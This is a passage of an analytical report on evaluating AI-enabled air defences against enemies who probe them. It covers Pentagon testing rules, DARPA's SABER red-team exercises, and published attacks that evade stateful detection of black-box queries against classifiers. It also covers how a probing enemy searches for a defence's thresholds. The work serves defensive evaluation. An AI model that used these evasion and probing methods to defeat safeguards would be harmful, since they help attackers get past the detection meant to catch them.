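The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required testing to ensure that they would work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and adds that these adversaries will be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Paul Scharre pointed out in notes on the text for the think tank CNAS (2023) that testing now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" in this result, rather than "ensure" it. The directive's policy section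 doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, or how long the adversary should have had to adapt.

The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if the countermeasures its developers expect differ substantially from those expected against the approved version. Officials must also monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. But many air defences are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous ones that protect a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks. A gun like the one in the notional battery would probably be exempt. Its developers would still have to test it against adaptive adversaries, but a new enemy tactic would not in itself trigger a senior review.

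The directive does not seem to have been revised in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing for an update to the directive's definitions. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had issued a new testing manual this year, but that manual deals with cyber testing during development.

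More detailed rules for AI took effect on 9 December 2024 with the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Survivability and lethality tests of AI-enabled systems must now include "interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The manual defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information, which would cover probing, and evasion as deceiving the system so that it gives wrong results. It doesn't require a team to interrogate the system and then use what they learn to evade it, so a programme could apparently comply by doing each separately from a standard list.

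The manual also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data away from the developers, so that they can't tune the system to it, and to let that set grow over time. But like a fixed list of test flights, the set can't reproduce an enemy that learns. Programmes must list the measures that they will re-evaluate after fielding because of "the rapidly changing threat environment", so an evaluator could cite the manual to support repeating a probe-budget test every few months. Its procedures don't require testers to measure reliability as a function of what the enemy has learned. The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it excludes any radar that learns its own settings that way.

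### DARPA's SABER exercises

The nearest official equivalent to a probe-budget test is SABER, a research programme DARPA announced on 12 March 2025. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a red team will attack self-driving ground vehicles in one exercise and small helicopter-type drones in another. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team starts without passwords, model weights or backdoors. It tries to slow the vehicles down and make the drones fail their missions, using anything from printed patterns to jamming and hacking.

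Several of these choices match the procedure above. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the red team will learn from one assessment to the next and that the experiments will compare different levels of access to the system. The red team will give the defenders feedback, but improving the defence is outside the programme's scope.

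The score is less useful to an evaluator. DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise by 10%, 20% and then 40% above its level in the first experiment. Suppose the weights are equal, and the first attack cuts performance to 60% of normal at half the maximum time and cost, which gives a score of 1.88. If the red team later achieves the same 60% with time and cost down to 27% of the maximum, the score is 2.63, and the programme has met its 40% target even though the attack does no more damage to the system. Reducing time and cost is a real gain for the attacker, but an evaluator would need P, T and C separately to plot reliability against effort.

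The four experiments in an exercise also come from one combined red team, so its runs amount to a single campaign, however many it makes. The team's tools improve during the exercise. If performance under attack falls between month one and month nine, testers can't tell from the results alone whether the team learned more about the vehicle or had better equipment.

In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). If the programme's 24 months began with that award, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. No results appear to be public yet, and outsiders may never see the figures, because much of the work is secret and DARPA reviews anything participants want to publish.

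## Limiting what probes reveal

A defender whose system loses reliability too quickly under probing can lengthen the enemy's search or update the system faster. To lengthen the search, the defender can hide the system's reactions, keep some capabilities unused until war, or detect the probing and respond to it.

### Hiding the reaction

The notional battery guarding the power station should hide its tracking radar first. To find a threshold among 40 positions, an enemy needs at least about 7 probes if it listens for the radar, and at least 22 if it watches only the gun. Holding fire would therefore achieve little against an enemy with a radio receiver. If the battery tracked drones with a camera or a heat sensor, which don't transmit, the enemy would have to rely on other reactions. By the same calculation, it would need at least 21 probes if it watched the crew run to the gun, and at least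 23 if it timed the crew's radio reports. An enemy that combined several of these signs would need fewer.

*How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), a commentary by Stanislav Gryshyn in sUAS News, describes Ukrainian crews who find targets on live video from drones and leave their radars off. They do this to avoid missiles that home on radar signals, but it also denies an observer the most informative reaction to a probe, the radar signal itself. However, cameras have a shorter range than radar in fog, and a single camera gives a drone's direction but not its distance. The method also depends on communications, which can fail. In October, Euronews reported that Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. Crews also need drills for staying silent, and McGovern (2025) says in the US Army article *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* that many armour and cavalry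 units have yet to write them.

If a radar has to transmit, its crew can make the signals less informative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* recounts how missile crews did this against the Wild Weasels, American aircraft that hunted air defence radars. The Weasels listened for a signal that meant a launch was imminent, so the crews learned to send it when they weren't about to fire. They also launched missiles in an aircraft's general direction and switched on the tracking radar only at the last moment to correct the missiles' course.

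The notional battery could copy the false signals by switching on its tracking radar for half the objects its classifier labels "not drone". An enemy would then get about 0.25 bits per probe instead of 0.77, and need at least 22 probes instead of 7. But the battery would spend radar time on birds and give radar-homing missiles more chances to find it. An adaptive radar that masks its goals makes a similar tradeoff.

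Random delays also help against an enemy that tries to find the threshold in one flight by timing the radar's reaction. If the software waits for a random time of up to 40 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers up to 2 km before the radar reacts. A reaction at 8 km could therefore follow a detection anywhere between 8 and 10 km, which leaves the enemy uncertain of the threshold by about 4 dB. A reaction at 2 km would raise that uncertainty to 12 dB but leave the gun little time to fire. A fixed delay would protect the battery only until the enemy worked it out and subtracted it.

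The battery can also pass its track to another unit, such as a gun or an interceptor drone several kilometres away, which then engages the target. The enemy then can't tell which sensor detected its drone, but it doesn't need to know that to plan a raid. It can treat the whole group as one detector and look for a flight path that draws no reaction from any unit.

### Keeping modes in reserve

An enemy can't probe a mode that the defender never uses. The US military holds back some characteristics and operating procedures of its sensors, weapons, communications and countermeasures for war or an emergency, and calls them wartime reserve modes. One example would be a radar waveform that crews never transmit in peacetime. These modes help most if the enemy doesn't know about them or misunderstands them, and an enemy that knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

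A reserve mode works like an update prepared in advance. In the earlier example, the enemy took 30 days to find a weakness and the defender took 45 days to correct it, which gave an average success rate of 69%. Suppose the defender notices the problem after 10 days and switches to a reserve mode with a different weakness. If the enemy needs another 30 days to find that weakness, it can exploit it for only five days before the correction to the ordinary mode is ready. Over the whole 75 days, the enemy can then exploit a weakness for 15 days instead of 45, and the battery's average success rate rises to 86%.

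The defender can do this only once per reserve mode, because by the end the enemy has learned that mode too. The example also assumes that the two modes are equally reliable and fail against different tactics. A new waveform would not help if the drones were getting through by flying behind a hill.

A reserve mode's reliability is harder to establish because an enemy might listen in on any open-range test. If testers can risk only 14 flights and all succeed, they can claim 81% reliability with 95% confidence, whereas 59 successful flights without a failure would let them claim 95% reliability. Crews also get less practice with the mode. *Electromagnetic Spectrum Support Activities* (2019), a US Air Force doctrine document, recommends simulators because crews can train on them without exposing sensitive capabilities. It also warns that if the Air Force doesn't model its electronic warfare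 fully, the effects may be weaker than expected without anyone knowing. A software update could also break a reserve mode without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it daily.

RAND's shelved models apply the idea to classifiers, at the price of weaker models.

### Noticing the search

Online services have tried to detect attackers by storing past queries and comparing each new one with them, because most searches for a decision boundary involve many similar queries. Researchers call this stateful detection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts as the classifier, a store of queries, a similarity measure, and a threshold. If a new query is too similar to an old one, the service refuses to answer or bans the account.

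*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for similar queries in an account's history. It also proposed a way round this defence, query blinding, which disguises the similarity between queries. Because the defence kept a separate history for each account, an attacker could also avoid detection by spreading queries across several accounts.

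*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares every query with those from all accounts. It turns small pieces of an image into short codes and keeps some of them as a fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many codes, which makes the comparison fast even with millions of stored queries. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, though the Boundary Attack took up to about 40 on average. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker persisted. Against the 2019 defence, persistent attackers succeeded 78–100% of the time.

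In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised attackers' success rate against Blacklight and three other stateful defences from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Their attacks used the rejections, each of which showed that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The adaptive attacks by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues showed that hiding the rejections doesn't solve the problem.

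The defence also raises false alarms when innocent queries are alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises comparisons between single pairs of queries for this reason. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive frames look almost the same. They add a second check for patterns over time in the model's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query based on the model's earlier outputs, whereas a camera's frames don't depend on them. In one mixed test, their method caught every attack sequence with a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method.

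### Signs of probing in the field

A battery could keep a similar record of each object it tracks, including the object's height, speed, apparent size and route, and how the battery reacted. Signs of probing would include nearly identical tracks, flights that change one quantity, such as height, in steps while keeping the rest the same, and wreckage with no warhead. Batteries would need to share their records, because an enemy can spread its probes among them, just as an online attacker spreads queries among accounts.

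All these signs can have innocent explanations. Friendly drones return by the same corridor every night, survey drones fly parallel lines over fields, and birds fly between roosts and feeding grounds. An unarmed drone may be a decoy meant only to waste ammunition. Suppose the log holds 1,000 groups of similar tracks a month, and 30 of them come from enemy probing. A detector that caught all the probing and had a 6% false-alarm rate would flag those 30 and about 58 innocent groups, so about one alarm in three would be real. With a 42% false-alarm rate, about one in 15 would be real.

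Lee and colleagues' second check suggests that a better sign is whether each flight depends on the battery's last reaction. In a halving search, the enemy makes the drone look smaller after a reaction and larger after no reaction. A search of six probes contains five such changes, and if the flights varied at random, all five would fit the pattern one time in 32. But with 30 innocent groups of flights to check, there is a 61% chance that at least one would fit by chance. The enemy could therefore finish a six-probe search before the defender had good evidence of it. The early steps of a halving search are also too large to look like repeats. A search of 250 flights for a paint scheme that fools a camera would be much easier to spot.

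A battery that notices probing can't refuse to answer as a website can, because the enemy can learn from silence too. It can hold fire, send misleading signals or move its threshold overnight, which can make a halving search settle on the wrong value. It can also choose at random among several classifiers, so that the same probe can draw different reactions. Any response that always follows detection would reveal that detection to the enemy, as Blacklight's rejections did. If the gun falls silent whenever flights repeat, an attentive enemy will conclude that the battery has noticed.

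Engineers can also use the record of a search to work out which weakness the enemy is approaching. If they start work 10 days before the enemy finishes, the update time falls from 45 days to 35, and the average success rate in the earlier example rises from 69% to 71% with no change in how the battery reacts.

### Shortening the update time

To fix a weakness an enemy has found, engineers need reliably labelled recordings of the drones that got through, and often extra flights with a similar drone. They then adjust the software or retrain the model, test the new version, install it on every unit and tell the crews what has changed. In *Robin Radar plays a cat-and-mouse game with smarter drones* (van der Ceelen, 2026), the technology chief of a Dutch radar maker describes this process at his company, which collects data on new drones in its own field trials and with defence partners, retrains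 its classifier, and updates existing radars remotely without replacing hardware. He doesn't say how long this takes.

Gryshyn writes that small development teams in Ukraine have sent drone software updates to front-line units within days of identifying a problem. He gives no specific cases, and a drone software update may need less testing than a change to what a gun will fire at.

Fielding new hardware takes months. On 29 August, Ukraine's defence minister said the country had field-tested four possible interceptors for Russia's jet-powered drones and needed to scale up production to thousands of units (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*). Russia had already launched 2,500 jet drones that month. On 1 October, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026) still described the defences as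 struggling to keep up.

Muchitsch (2026) reports in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that the interception rate for jet drones rose from 50–60% at the beginning of the summer to 77.4% by 3 December. The lower figure probably applies to June, since July's totals imply a rate of at least 57% for jet drones even if Ukraine stopped all the other drones that month. The correction was therefore well advanced but incomplete about six months after the jets arrived in large numbers. An evaluator who expects the enemy to respond with faster or higher-flying drones should enter an update time of months, not days.

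Standard equipment speeds up corrections. *Electromagnetic Spectrum Support Activities* criticises the practice of each US aircraft programme buying its own radar warning receiver, because the resulting variety slows reprogramming. But an enemy also learns faster when units are identical. In the earlier example of five batteries, shared settings cut the search from 30 clean probes to six. A defender might therefore standardise the hardware and the update process but vary the settings.

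### When an update breaks something

A hurried update can fix the new weakness but break something that worked before. A model retrained to catch low, slow drones may start to miss small, fast ones, or fire at geese. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024), in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, note that developers usually freeze a model after validation to avoid introducing new faults, which gives attackers a fixed target to search.

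The correction-cycle formula shows how much reliability a defender could give up for faster updates. In the earlier example, cutting the update time from 45 days to 15 raised average reliability from 69% to 80%. If rushing lowered reliability against ordinary drones from 95% to 90%, the average would still be 77%. The slower process would be better only if reliability against ordinary drones fell below about 79%. If each rushed update lowered that figure by five points and nobody repaired the damage, the defender would be worse off after the fourth update than with slow, careful ones.

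Engineers can catch much of this damage without flying anything. They can run thousands of old sensor recordings through both versions overnight and check every drone that the old version detected and the new one missed. They still need a few live flights to learn how crews will respond to the new version and whether it slows the radar down. Installing the update on one battery first, and keeping the old version ready to restore, limits the harm if the tests miss something.

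### When holding fire pays

Holding fire has a more obvious cost, because some of the drones that look like probes may be armed. Suppose 500 attacks a month come at the defence, along with 30 probes, a tenth of them armed. If the crews hold fire on all the probes, three armed drones get through that they might have stopped. In return, suppose the enemy now takes 60 days instead of 30 to find each weakness, while updates still take 45 days. With the earlier success rates of 95% before the enemy finds a weakness and 51% afterwards, the averages are

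0.95 − 0.44 × 45/(30 + 45) = 0.69 when the crews fire

0.95 − 0.44 × 45/(60 + 45) = 0.76 when they hold fire

The difference, before rounding, is 7.5 percentage points, or about 38 fewer leaks (attacks that get through) in 500 attacks. Subtracting the three armed probes leaves the defender with about 35 fewer leaks a month. Even if all 30 probes were armed, the exchange would slightly favour the defender on numbers alone. A commander would still refuse it if one of those drones might destroy the power station's only spare transformer.

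The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Leaks avoided per month | Leaks added per month | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 3 | 35 fewer |
| Updates take 2 days | 7 | 3 | 4 fewer |
| Only 30 attacks a month | 2 | 3 | 1 more |
| Learning time rises only to 31 days | 2 | 3 | 1 more |
| Crews also hold fire on 6% of real attacks | 38 | 26 | 12 fewer |
| Crews also hold fire on 42% of real attacks | 38 | 163 | 125 more |

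Holding fire does more harm than good below about 40 attacks a month, or if it adds less than two days to the enemy's search. The delay can easily be that short by accident. If the tracking radar still switches on for every drone that the classifier recognises, an enemy with a receiver hardly needs the gun to fire, and the defender gains almost nothing from accepting the three leaks.

The last two rows use the false-alarm rates from Lee and colleagues' experiments to show the effect of crews mistaking attacks for probes. The defence would have stopped about 76% of those attacks, so each mistake adds about three-quarters of a leak on average. The benefit of holding fire therefore depends on how well crews can tell probes from attacks.

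Holding fire also causes leaks before it brings any benefit. In the first 30 days, the enemy is still searching under either policy, so the defender suffers the damage from three drones and gains nothing. In the next 30 days, holding fire lets the defence stop 95% of attacks instead of 51%, preventing about 220 leaks. If the commander expects the fighting to last only three weeks, the crews should fire.

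If a defender holds fire during a probe, the enemy may also think it has found a blind spot and send its next raid within range of the defender's guns. The defender can't count on this, because a cautious enemy would repeat the probe first.

### Whether to rely on secrecy

Many of these measures work better if the enemy doesn't know about them. An enemy without information has to use probes to learn what it could otherwise have read in a sales brochure or a captured manual, and a reserve mode loses most of its value once the enemy knows it. On this view, a system keeps its tested reliability for as long as the enemy remains ignorant, and publishing test results or design details shortens that time.

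Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities deliberately. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) describes a trade-off between revealing a capability for political advantage and hiding it to keep it effective in war. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when something else could duplicate it, or when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines American cases, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. If an enemy could find a sensor's weakness in 30 days of probing, a government would struggle to justify doubting that the enemy could counter the sensor.

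The argument against relying on secrecy is that enemies eventually learn secrets by capturing equipment, recruiting insiders and buying export versions. Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, since it raised the accuracy of RAND's model under attack by only ten percentage points. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that evaluators should test a defence against attackers who know how it works.

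Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Lee and colleagues follow this principle by publishing their design and hiding only the random numbers it uses. A battery could treat its current threshold, the random delays and the choice among classifiers as its key. An enemy that captured a unit would learn the range of possible settings but not the ones in use elsewhere, provided the defender changed those after the loss. Changing the key does not alter the range of the gun or the hill that blocks the radar, so an enemy that learns them can go on using them.

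The two positions lead to different figures for the commander. Someone who relies on secrecy would report the 95% from the trials, which holds only while the enemy is ignorant. In the running example, that lasts about 30 days of probing, or until the enemy captures a unit. Someone who assumes the enemy knows the design would report the result against a fully informed red team, perhaps 51%. Losing a unit wouldn't lower that figure, though an enemy could still find something the red team missed.

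The evaluator should report both figures, because a commander who has only the higher one might leave the power station with too few guns after the first month, and a commander who has only the lower one might keep guns there in the first weeks when another site needs them more. The evaluator should also list the events that would move the battery from one figure to the other, such as the loss of a unit or a run of flights that seem to respond to the battery's reactions. If losing the power station would be intolerable, the commander should plan its defence on the lower figure.
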